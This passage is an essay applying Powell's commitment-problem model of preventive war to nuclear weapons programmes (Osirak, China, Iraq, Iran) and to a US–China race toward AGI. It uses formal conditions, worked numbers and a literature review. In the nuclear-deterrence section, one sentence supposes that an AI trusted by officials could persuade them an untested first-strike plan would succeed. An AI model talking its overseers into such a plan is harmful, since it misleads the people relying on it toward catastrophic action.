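# Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" and the race toward AGI

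## Powell's model: when a coming shift in power leads to war

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states both prefer some deal to war but fail to make it, because one side will later have reason to break the deal and nothing can force it to comply. The problem is most severe when power is about to shift. A state that will soon be much stronger (the rising state) can promise moderation today, but its rival (the declining state) knows that the rising state will have little reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. Political scientists call this preventive war, because the state that starts it wants to stop the other from becoming stronger later. It differs from pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it believes that an attack on it is imminent.

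In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell expressed the argument as a single inequality comparing the size of the coming shift in power with what the two sides save by staying at peace. Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had wars, coups and civil conflicts in mind. The same reasoning now appears in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, because the first state to develop it might quickly gain a great deal of power.

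### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a small example to show why this makes war puzzling. Two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 less the $20), so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. Similarly, as long as states lose something by fighting and their leaders are not drawn to risk, there is normally a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Fearon concluded that many familiar explanations, such as that a leader expected to gain from war or that no world government exists to prevent it, are not enough because they do not explain why the two sides did not take one of these better deals.

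Fearon found three reasons why rational leaders might go to war. The first is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reason to exaggerate, so talking may not settle who is stronger or more determined. Before the war of 1904, Japan had a better army than most Russians thought. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder if it had explained in detail how it planned to win. The second reason is that the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes want the same throne. Fearon had doubts about this one, since states can usually add side payments or tie one issue to another, and could in principle take turns or draw lots. The third is the commitment problem.

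Powell took the idea of drawing lots further. Suppose that two states want a territory that nobody can divide, that one of them would win a war for it with probability 0.4, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to that state and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the other. If they drew lots with the same odds, the draw would be worth 0.4 and 0.6. Both states do better with the draw, whatever the odds, as long as war destroys some of the value. So there is always a deal that both prefer to war, even over something indivisible such as a throne. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the loser of the draw can still go to war. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

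That leaves information and commitment. Most formal work before 2006 had concentrated on information, but Powell thought this explained some wars poorly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and it is hard to believe that the two sides were still discovering each other's strength that late. In the usual models, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always makes that concession, however large, because it keeps whatever the two save by not fighting. But in 1939, the British government became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as it grew surer of what that was. Powell accepts that there was uncertainty throughout the crisis and that it probably affected when the war came, but he judges that Britain and Germany would have fought sooner or later even with full knowledge of each other. To study such wars, he leaves out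 private information altogether.

### The condition for war

Two states divide a pie of size 1 in each of infinitely many periods. The pie might be territory or influence. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining, and either can go to war in any period. The rest of the notation follows.

- δ is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period relative to this one.
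- B is the value today of all the pies, present and future. It equals 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ).
- p(t) is state 1's chance of winning a war that starts in period t, and d is the fraction of the total that war destroys.
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the lock-in payoffs: what each state can secure for itself by fighting in period t, whatever the other does. If the winner takes everything that survives the war, M₁(t) = p(t)(1 − d)B and M₂(t) = [1 − p(t)](1 − d)B.

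Now suppose that state 1 wants to buy off state 2 in period t. It can hand over the whole of the current pie, which is worth 1. It cannot hand over future pies, because they do not exist yet, and for those it can only make promises. State 2 has to ask which promises to believe. From the next period on, state 1 will be able to go to war and collect M₁(t+1). It will never settle for less than that, so any promise that would leave it with less is empty. All the pies from the next period onward are worth B at that point, which leaves at most B − M₁(t+1) for state 2. Seen from today, the most that state 1 can credibly offer is therefore

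1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

State 2 can get M₂(t) by fighting at once. It fights if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Today's pie plus the discounted value of the rest is just the total, so 1 + δB = B, and the right side shortens to B − δM₁(t+1). Moving the terms across and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures the shift in power as the growth, after discounting, in what the rising state can lock in. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount peace saves, which equals the total minus both states' lock-in payoffs. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus.

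The rising state loses by this war and would give up more to avoid it, but it has nothing more to give. Powell points out in a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that anything that raises the amount the rising state can commit to giving, such as access to loans or aid from a third party, eases the problem. By the same logic, war is more likely in lean years, when the current pie is small.

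The declining state doesn't need to expect an attack to go to war. Fearon, who set out a version of the preventive war argument in 1995, stressed that it fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its policy threatened Austria-Hungary's stability, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it produced the First World War by itself.

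### A worked example

Let δ be 0.9, so B is 10. The rising state starts with a 0.4 chance of winning a war, and war destroys a fifth of everything (d = 0.2). The lock-in payoffs are 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 for the rising state and 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 for the declining one. They add up to 8, leaving a bargaining surplus of 2.

Suppose first that the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 0.8 in the next period and stay there. It will then be able to lock in 6.4. The most the rising state can credibly offer today is the current pie plus the discounted remainder, 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.4) = 4.24. The declining state can get 4.8 by fighting, so it fights. This matches the condition for war, since the shift is 0.9 × 6.4 − 3.2 = 2.56, which is more than 2. Together the two states lose 2 because the rising state cannot credibly offer another 0.56.

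Now let the chance of winning rise to the same 0.8, but by 0.1 in each of four steps.

| Period | Rising state's chance of winning | M₁ | M₂ | Shift by the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 and after | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | none |

Each step is well below the surplus of 2. The rising state can hand over the entire pie in periods 0 to 3, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 today. After that it will insist on 6.4 out of 10, and the remaining 3.6 is worth about 2.36 today. The declining state can therefore get about 5.80 by waiting but only 4.8 by fighting, so peace holds. The rising state has no reason to break the arrangement early, even though it receives nothing for four periods. In period 3, for example, getting 6.4 one period later is worth 5.76 to it,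 while fighting would bring only 5.6.

The gradual shift avoids war only because these states are fairly impatient. If δ is 0.99, getting the whole pie for four periods is worth little compared with the long future in which the rising state takes most of it. B is now 100, and the declining state can get 48 by fighting but only about 38.5 by waiting, so it attacks at the outset. With these numbers, the four-step shift leads to war once δ passes roughly 0.95, while the single jump does so from about 0.81. Whether a shift is rapid enough to cause war therefore depends on how heavily the states discount the future as well as how long the shift takes.

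In this case, with δ at 0.99, war occurs even though the inequality fails at every step. The largest single-step shift is 7.6, while the surplus is 20. Powell presents the inequality as a sufficient condition, which means that fighting is certain where it holds but may also occur where it does not. Krainin (2015) derived a sufficient condition that covers slower change and concluded that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

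For a single step between very patient states the result is simple enough to remember. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, then as δ approaches 1 the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The declining state compares what it would lose by waiting with what war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of all future benefits, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. If war destroys half or more, no shift is enough, since Δ would have to be greater than 1. The result therefore depends heavily on d, the share that war destroys. In Fearon's version, each state loses a fixed amount once by fighting. For very patient states, that loss becomes negligible relative to the stakes, so almost any lasting shift would lead to war. In Powell's model, war destroys a share of all future benefits, so the loss still matters however patient the states are.

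### First strikes and strategic ground

Powell shows that one condition underlies three commitment problems that Fearon had treated separately: preventive war, the advantages of striking first, and bargaining over strategic territory.

A first-strike advantage can also lead to war. If state 1 wins with probability p + f when it attacks first and p − f when the other side does, letting its rival strike first lowers its chance of winning by 2f. Between very patient states, no peaceful division can last if 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the formula above with 2f in place of Δ. If war destroys a fifth of the total, two evenly matched states meet this condition if each would win 65% of the time by striking first and 35% of the time if the other struck first. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking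 first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

Some concessions also shift power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights is harder to beat, so a state that gives them up will be weaker in its next dispute. In 1939 the Finns refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because they expected Stalin to use the gain to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But concessions of this kind need not lead to war. In a 1996 model that Powell takes up, Fearon found that if small concessions produce only small changes in power, the stronger side makes its gains gradually, and the other side never finds it worthwhile to fight over the next concession.

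War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in the other state's power, for instance because the territory includes a mountain pass. The size of jump required depends on which state makes the offers. If the state making the concession does, it keeps the surplus from avoiding war, which offsets some of its loss of power. Powell finds that between very patient states, the jump must then exceed d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 0.25. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a jump of any size can be enough.

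### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. The models above include the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed, which real states pay every year to deter their rivals. If a war would probably remove the rival for good, a state may prefer to fight once and spend the money it saves on something else.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of the two states' combined resources that each spends on its forces in every period, and let d be the share that war destroys. If the states are very patient and arming for an attack brings no advantage, at least one of them prefers war whenever d < m₁ + m₂. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the resources, at least one state prefers war once the two together spend more than a fifth on arms. If arming for an attack does bring an advantage, this happens at even lower levels of spending.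 Both states would be better off if they could bind themselves to disarm, so this too is a commitment problem, though it doesn't depend on how fast power shifts.

President Eisenhower seems to have reasoned along these lines in 1953, when the United States could still have fought the Soviet Union before the Soviets acquired a large nuclear force. In a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes from a 1982 book by the historian John Gaddis, Eisenhower assumed that America could deter the Soviets by staying ready at any moment to inflict the greater loss. But if the cost of that readiness continued indefinitely, he wrote, it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start the war at the best moment it could choose. The United States did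 not start a war, but the letter is good evidence that a leader who trusted deterrence could seriously consider doing so because of the cost of maintaining it.

### What the model assumes

The main result concerns two states, each of which acts as a single person would. Powell also considers states divided into factions. A ruling faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country if victory would help it stay in office, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise it a large enough share once it has lost power. The restriction to two states is harder to judge. In his later chapter, Powell calls it a limitation of the existing models and notes that a third party that changed sides could alter the balance between the other two very quickly.

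The model also assumes that both states know everything relevant about each other. This assumption isolates the mechanism, and neither Powell nor Fearon thinks it describes real crises. Fearon expects commitment problems to be worse when states also have private information about their motives.

Powell's model also assumes that war settles the matter for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that most wars do not, since 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. They ask how fighting can remove the problem that caused it if both states survive. In their model, war is a series of battles with bargaining in between, and the size of the shift in power depends on how long each side can credibly threaten to fight on. Large, rapid shifts are then not sufficient for war. Part of Powell's argument still holds, because his inequality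 requires only that fighting secures some expected share of the future, which is possible without total victory. But a limited war that leaves the rival free to resume its rise secures a smaller share, which lowers M₂ and weakens the case for attacking.

In the model, neither state chooses the shift in power, which might come from one economy growing faster than the other. Powell later conceded that the shift his condition requires seems very large, and that states can usually offset part of a change in power by arming more. He called it an open question how much the mechanism matters in practice. The strongest statistical support he could cite comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control tend to lock in their policies, but he thought this evidence had limited relevance to places with weak institutions. For civil wars, he cited a study of thirty randomly chosen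 cases, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting.

States can also shape their own rise. Fearon observed that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. When a state chooses to cause the shift, as with a nuclear weapons programme, its rival can bargain over that choice or attack the programme before it is finished.

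## Preventive strikes on nuclear weapons programmes

A nuclear weapon might shift the balance of power between two states by a quarter within a few years, which economic growth rarely does. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that power shifts large and fast enough to cause war almost always come from a state's decision to build new military capabilities. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates this with Japan and Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran's economy has, if anything, been declining relative to that of the United States, yet a bomb would make Iran safe from American invasion for the first time.

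A rival may be able to deter a weapons programme, unlike economic growth. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a weaker state decides whether to pay for a programme that will make it stronger only later. A stronger rival receives a signal that may reveal that decision, and then either offers a division of the benefits or goes to war before the weapons are ready.

The outcome depends on the size of the shift in power, the cost of the programme and the rival's chance of detecting it. If the shift would harm the rival less than a war would, the rival tolerates the programme. If the shift would do more harm than a war and the rival would probably detect the programme, the weaker state doesn't build, since it would pay for weapons and be attacked before it had them. War becomes possible when the shift is large and the programme is cheap enough and easy enough to hide. The rival then cannot tell a state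 with a secret programme from a state with none, and it sometimes attacks a state that has none.

Preventive war over a hidden nuclear programme requires both secrecy and a commitment problem. A rival fears such a programme only because the other state could not credibly promise not to use its new strength. Kocher therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war.

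### How strong a suspicion is enough

The running example can illustrate how sure a state must be before it attacks, though this is not Debs and Monteiro's own model. With the same numbers as before (δ = 0.9, d = 0.2), the state that may be rising can lock in 3.2 today. The declining state offers it 0.32 of each pie, just enough to keep the peace, and keeps 0.68. The declining state doesn't know whether a hidden programme will raise the other side's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 in the next period.

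If there is no programme, waiting is worth 6.8 to the declining state. If there is one, the declining state keeps 0.68 now and can get only 3.6 from the next period on, so waiting is worth 0.68 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.92. Fighting is worth 4.8 in either case. If q is the probability that the declining state gives to the programme's existence, it fights when

4.8 > 3.92q + 6.8(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 69%. A state that attacks right at this threshold will be wrong about three times in ten.

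In general, with Δ as the jump in the chance of winning, the declining state fights when

qδΔ(1 − d) > d.

For very patient states, this is Powell's condition with the shift in power multiplied by the probability that it is coming. The threshold is very sensitive to how much war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the total instead of a fifth, the threshold drops from 69% to 31%. A state that expects a quick victory with little destruction may therefore act on a suspicion that it thinks is probably false.

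With the same numbers, a programme that stays secret until it succeeds is worth 0.32 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.08 to the weaker state, against 3.2 without one. Suppose the programme costs 0.5 and the rival attacks only when it detects something. Building is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above about 83%. If detection is less likely than that, neither side can settle on a predictable course. If the rival were sure there was no programme, it would never attack on suspicion, which would make building worthwhile. If it were sure there was one, it would attack without waiting for proof. The weaker state can't prevent an attack with a larger offer either, because the offer would reveal the programme, and even the whole of the current pie would be too little.

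### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro treat the American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but the Bush administration believed it did.

Critics have questioned whether uncertainty did much to cause the Iraq War. The political scientist David Lake, whom Kocher quotes, objected that almost everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. One of Kocher's readers objected, conversely, that the CIA had told the president in the autumn of 2002 that Iraq had none. Kocher replied that officials might have suspected the CIA's source of being a double agent, or found other evidence more compelling.

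I think Lake's objection is less damaging than it looks, because a declining state attacks just as readily when it is 70% sure as when it is 95% sure.

The result arises because the programme's existence is hard to observe, however confident leaders feel. The objection is stronger if no evidence would have changed leaders' minds. In that case Iraq could not have prevented the war by being more open, and the claim that visibility keeps the peace would not apply.

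### China, 1963–64

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than discuss an attack. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ranged from sabotage and blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought overt force was unrealistic and warned that acting without Soviet approval carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation.

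Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, thought the feared shift in power was small. He argued in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In an April 1964 study of possible attacks, he added that Washington might not have found all the targets, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that it would probably rebuild underground. He estimated that a strike would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years.

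A delay of that length may avoid only a small part of the declining state's loss. In the running example, the state loses 2.88 if it waits when it knows about the programme. Suppose that a period is a year and that a strike postpones the shift without preventing it. A delay of T years then avoids a fraction 1 − δᵀ of the loss. For four or five years, that is 34 to 41% when δ is 0.9 but only 4 or 5% when δ is 0.99. Patience makes a decisive war more attractive, as the four-step example showed, but it reduces the share of the loss that a delay avoids, because a patient state gives more weight to the years after the shift.

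Johnson was right to worry about the targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. In August 1964 the analysts still described that plant as behind schedule, though it had begun producing months earlier, and they expected no test before the end of the year. Estimates had varied widely from the start. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, a collection of documents edited by Burr and Richelson (2001), includes an Air Force forecast that China might test as early as 1961, when the CIA expected a test in 1963.

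On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than attacking alone and without provocation, and he agreed. They remained open to joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest ten days later. An election was also weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October. It did not then attack its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson judge that an American attack would have done far more harm than good.

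China's programme was visible enough for the State Department to say publicly in September that a test might be near, but the possibility of an American attack had not stopped it. Seeing a programme helps a rival deter it only if the rival would rather fight than live with the result. Kennedy and Robert Johnson disagreed about whether fighting was better than accepting a Chinese bomb, mainly because they disagreed about how much power a few bombs would give China.

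### Osirak, 1981

Israel feared a much larger shift in power. After its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and that Israel needed to destroy only one site. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

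The evidence of a weapons programme was weaker than Begin suggested. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was monitoring it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until the attack triggered one. She adds in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that Iraq meant to use the reactor to build know-how for later use in a different reactor better suited to making plutonium.

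Saddam responded to the raid on the Osirak reactor with a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Nobody can say for certain how far Iraq would have got with Osirak intact. Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, particularly during his long war with Iran. But the raid clearly didn't end Iraqi interest in the bomb, and it moved the work out of sight. Fuhrmann points out that some nuclear sites escaped bombing during the 1991 war partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. That experience probably made it easier to believe in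 2003 that Iraq had a hidden programme.

### Iran, 2025–26

Iran was much further along than Iraq had been. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The two governments knew much more about Iran's material than about its intentions. The United States joined the twelve-day campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan.

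Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that strikes hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The first campaign had not settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, whatever part the programme played in starting that war.

The attacks destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also left the outside world unable to verify what remained. The IAEA put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attack began. It can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan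 enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

In the terms of the running example, the strikes may have reduced or delayed the feared shift, but they have also made q much harder to estimate. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, the level used in weapons. Without inspections, its rivals will find it hard to tell whether that is a bargaining position or a plan.

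### Do strikes delay the bomb?

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The sample is small and includes several attacks on the same countries, so it is a limited guide to what the next strike would achieve.

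The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the case for an attack in international law is also weakest at this stage. The attacker usually has the least reason then to be confident that a weapons programme exists. A state that waits for better evidence gives its rival time to spread out its facilities and train more people.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her Belfer Center brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. A state that already controls the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade a divided leadership that it needs a bomb. In 2011 she gave Iran as an example of a state that an attack might push towards a weapon. She calls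 this pattern a plausible hypothesis. Without inspections, the Iranian case cannot yet confirm or refute it.

### Why most nuclear states escaped attack

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. None suffered an attack on its nuclear facilities before it had its first bomb. If nuclear weapons shift power as much as leaders often fear, Powell's condition seems to predict more wars than this.

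One reason is that many of these states had little to fight over with the countries strong enough to stop them. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and conflicting foreign policy interests each made this more likely. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. According to the replication record for Fuhrmann and Kreps, Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code. This rules out an error in the calculation, but it isn't a new test of the theory.

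Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that fear of condemnation did not appear to affect them. But Fuhrmann's own survey describes how India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute in the 1980s, partly because officials feared international condemnation. The United States held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the expected military toll, and a negotiated deal ended the crisis for a time. These cases may differ from the statistical finding because the study counts plans to attack together with actual attacks. The risks of a strike may do little to stop leaders from considering one but still stop them from ordering it.

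The balance of power before the shift also matters. *Unfair fights*, a study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, found that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. The dominant power would lose little in such a war, and the outcome is fairly certain. This pattern fits Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor and the American invasion of Iraq better than it fits a war with China or the Soviet Union.

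Leaders may also overestimate the shift in power. A few bombs can make a state very hard to invade without letting it take much from others, and the Chinese case is consistent with this. If this holds generally, most nuclear programmes shift power by less than the jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in the running example, and many would fall short of the 25 points needed for preventive war when war destroys a fifth of the total.

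Finally, the record leaves out the programmes that states never started because they expected an attack. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that such cases exist, and that the states that did go ahead often thought they were safe. A low number of attacks could therefore mean either that the threat of preventive war works very well or that states hardly ever find such a war worth fighting.

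## A state nearing AGI

A state that sees a rival approaching AGI faces much the same choice as one watching a rival's nuclear weapons programme, except that nobody knows how much power AGI would bring. The boldest claim is that AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival without suffering intolerable harm. Whether Powell's condition is met depends on how much of this claim is true.

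### AGI in Powell's terms

The rising state is the country closest to AGI, currently the United States, and the declining state is its main rival, China. If China took the lead, they would swap roles. M₁(t+1) is what the leading state could secure by force once it had AGI, and M₂(t) is what the rival can secure by fighting now.

Powell did not apply his condition to AI, so the figures below extend the running example and are not estimates. As before, δ is 0.9 and the leading state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today. If war destroys a fifth of the total, the rival can get 4.8 by fighting at once. The share that war destroys varies in the last column of the table.

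| With AGI, the leading state would win | It could lock in | Most it can offer today | Rival fights if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the same 0.4 chance | 3.2 | 7.12 | never fights |
| with a 0.8 chance | 6.4 | 4.24 | 24% |
| for certain, in an equally destructive war | 8.0 | 2.80 | 33% |
| for certain, at no cost | 10.0 | 1.00 | 83% |

If the leading state will soon be certain to win a war that destroys nothing, it can take everything from the next period on, so no promise to share later is credible. It can offer the rival only the current pie, which is worth 1. War now is worth 0.6 × (1 − d) × 10 to the rival, which is more than 1 unless war destroys over 83% of the total. If AGI leaves the leading state's chance of winning at 0.4, the condition for war fails and the two states can reach a deal.

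The assumption that victory would destroy nothing matters as much as the assumption that it would be certain. If a later war would be as destructive as one today, the threshold drops from 83% to 33%. If the leading state instead started with a 0.6 chance of winning, its rival would have less to save by fighting, and the threshold would drop from 83% to 75%.

Even a large shift in power need not cause war if it happens slowly enough. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the pie and that the leading state is still some periods away from being able to win with certainty and without destroying anything. Until then, it can give its rival the whole pie each period. Six whole pies are worth about 4.7 today and seven about 5.2, so the rival will wait if the shift takes at least seven periods.

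### The case for danger

The main reason to expect a fast shift is that AI systems can help build their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could become an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. AGI might then soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited in the paper, more than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

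Rendall and colleagues think that the United States or China might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. An attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would. Drawing on a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This last reason is weaker now that the two governments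 have agreed to talks on the subject, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Researchers disagree widely about the overall risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

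Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains opposing essays on the question, commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Powell's model gives a further reason to doubt Kreps's conclusion. Openness prevents wars that start from misjudgement but not those that start from a commitment problem, and a faster race worsens that problem by making more of the shift in power happen in each period.

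### Would AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which gives the rival less reason to fight now in two ways. Suppose a war between them would destroy 90% of the total. Fighting now is then worth only 0.6 to the rival, so it would rather take the current pie and lose everything afterwards. And if war stayed this destructive after AGI, the leading state could lock in at most 1 out of 10, even if it was certain to win, so it could credibly offer the rival a deal worth 9.1 today.

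The second result holds only if the rival keeps a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon rejects this view in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

According to the editors' account, Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable against a nuclear power that had prepared for one. The attacker would have to carry out an extremely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon sees similar obstacles to a perfect defence. He concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional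 military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. In Powell's terms, M₁(t+1) would hardly grow.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident. When Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of, they reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about such a system to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

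The point about testing still holds fairly well against this reply. A president who ordered a first strike would have to trust that an untried plan would destroy almost every warhead, since the few that remained could destroy several cities. A more intelligent AI might produce a better plan, but the president still could not test it beforehand. An AI that officials had come to trust in other high-stakes work might still persuade them that the plan would succeed.

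Fearon's argument is weaker for forms of coercion that nuclear weapons don't deter. He thinks the greater danger of AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine whole societies. A state with the same tools might be able to weaken or bring down a rival's government without an invasion. The rival would find it hard to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack that nobody could trace. The leading state might then gain a great deal even though the rival's missiles were safe.

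### What leaders believe about AGI

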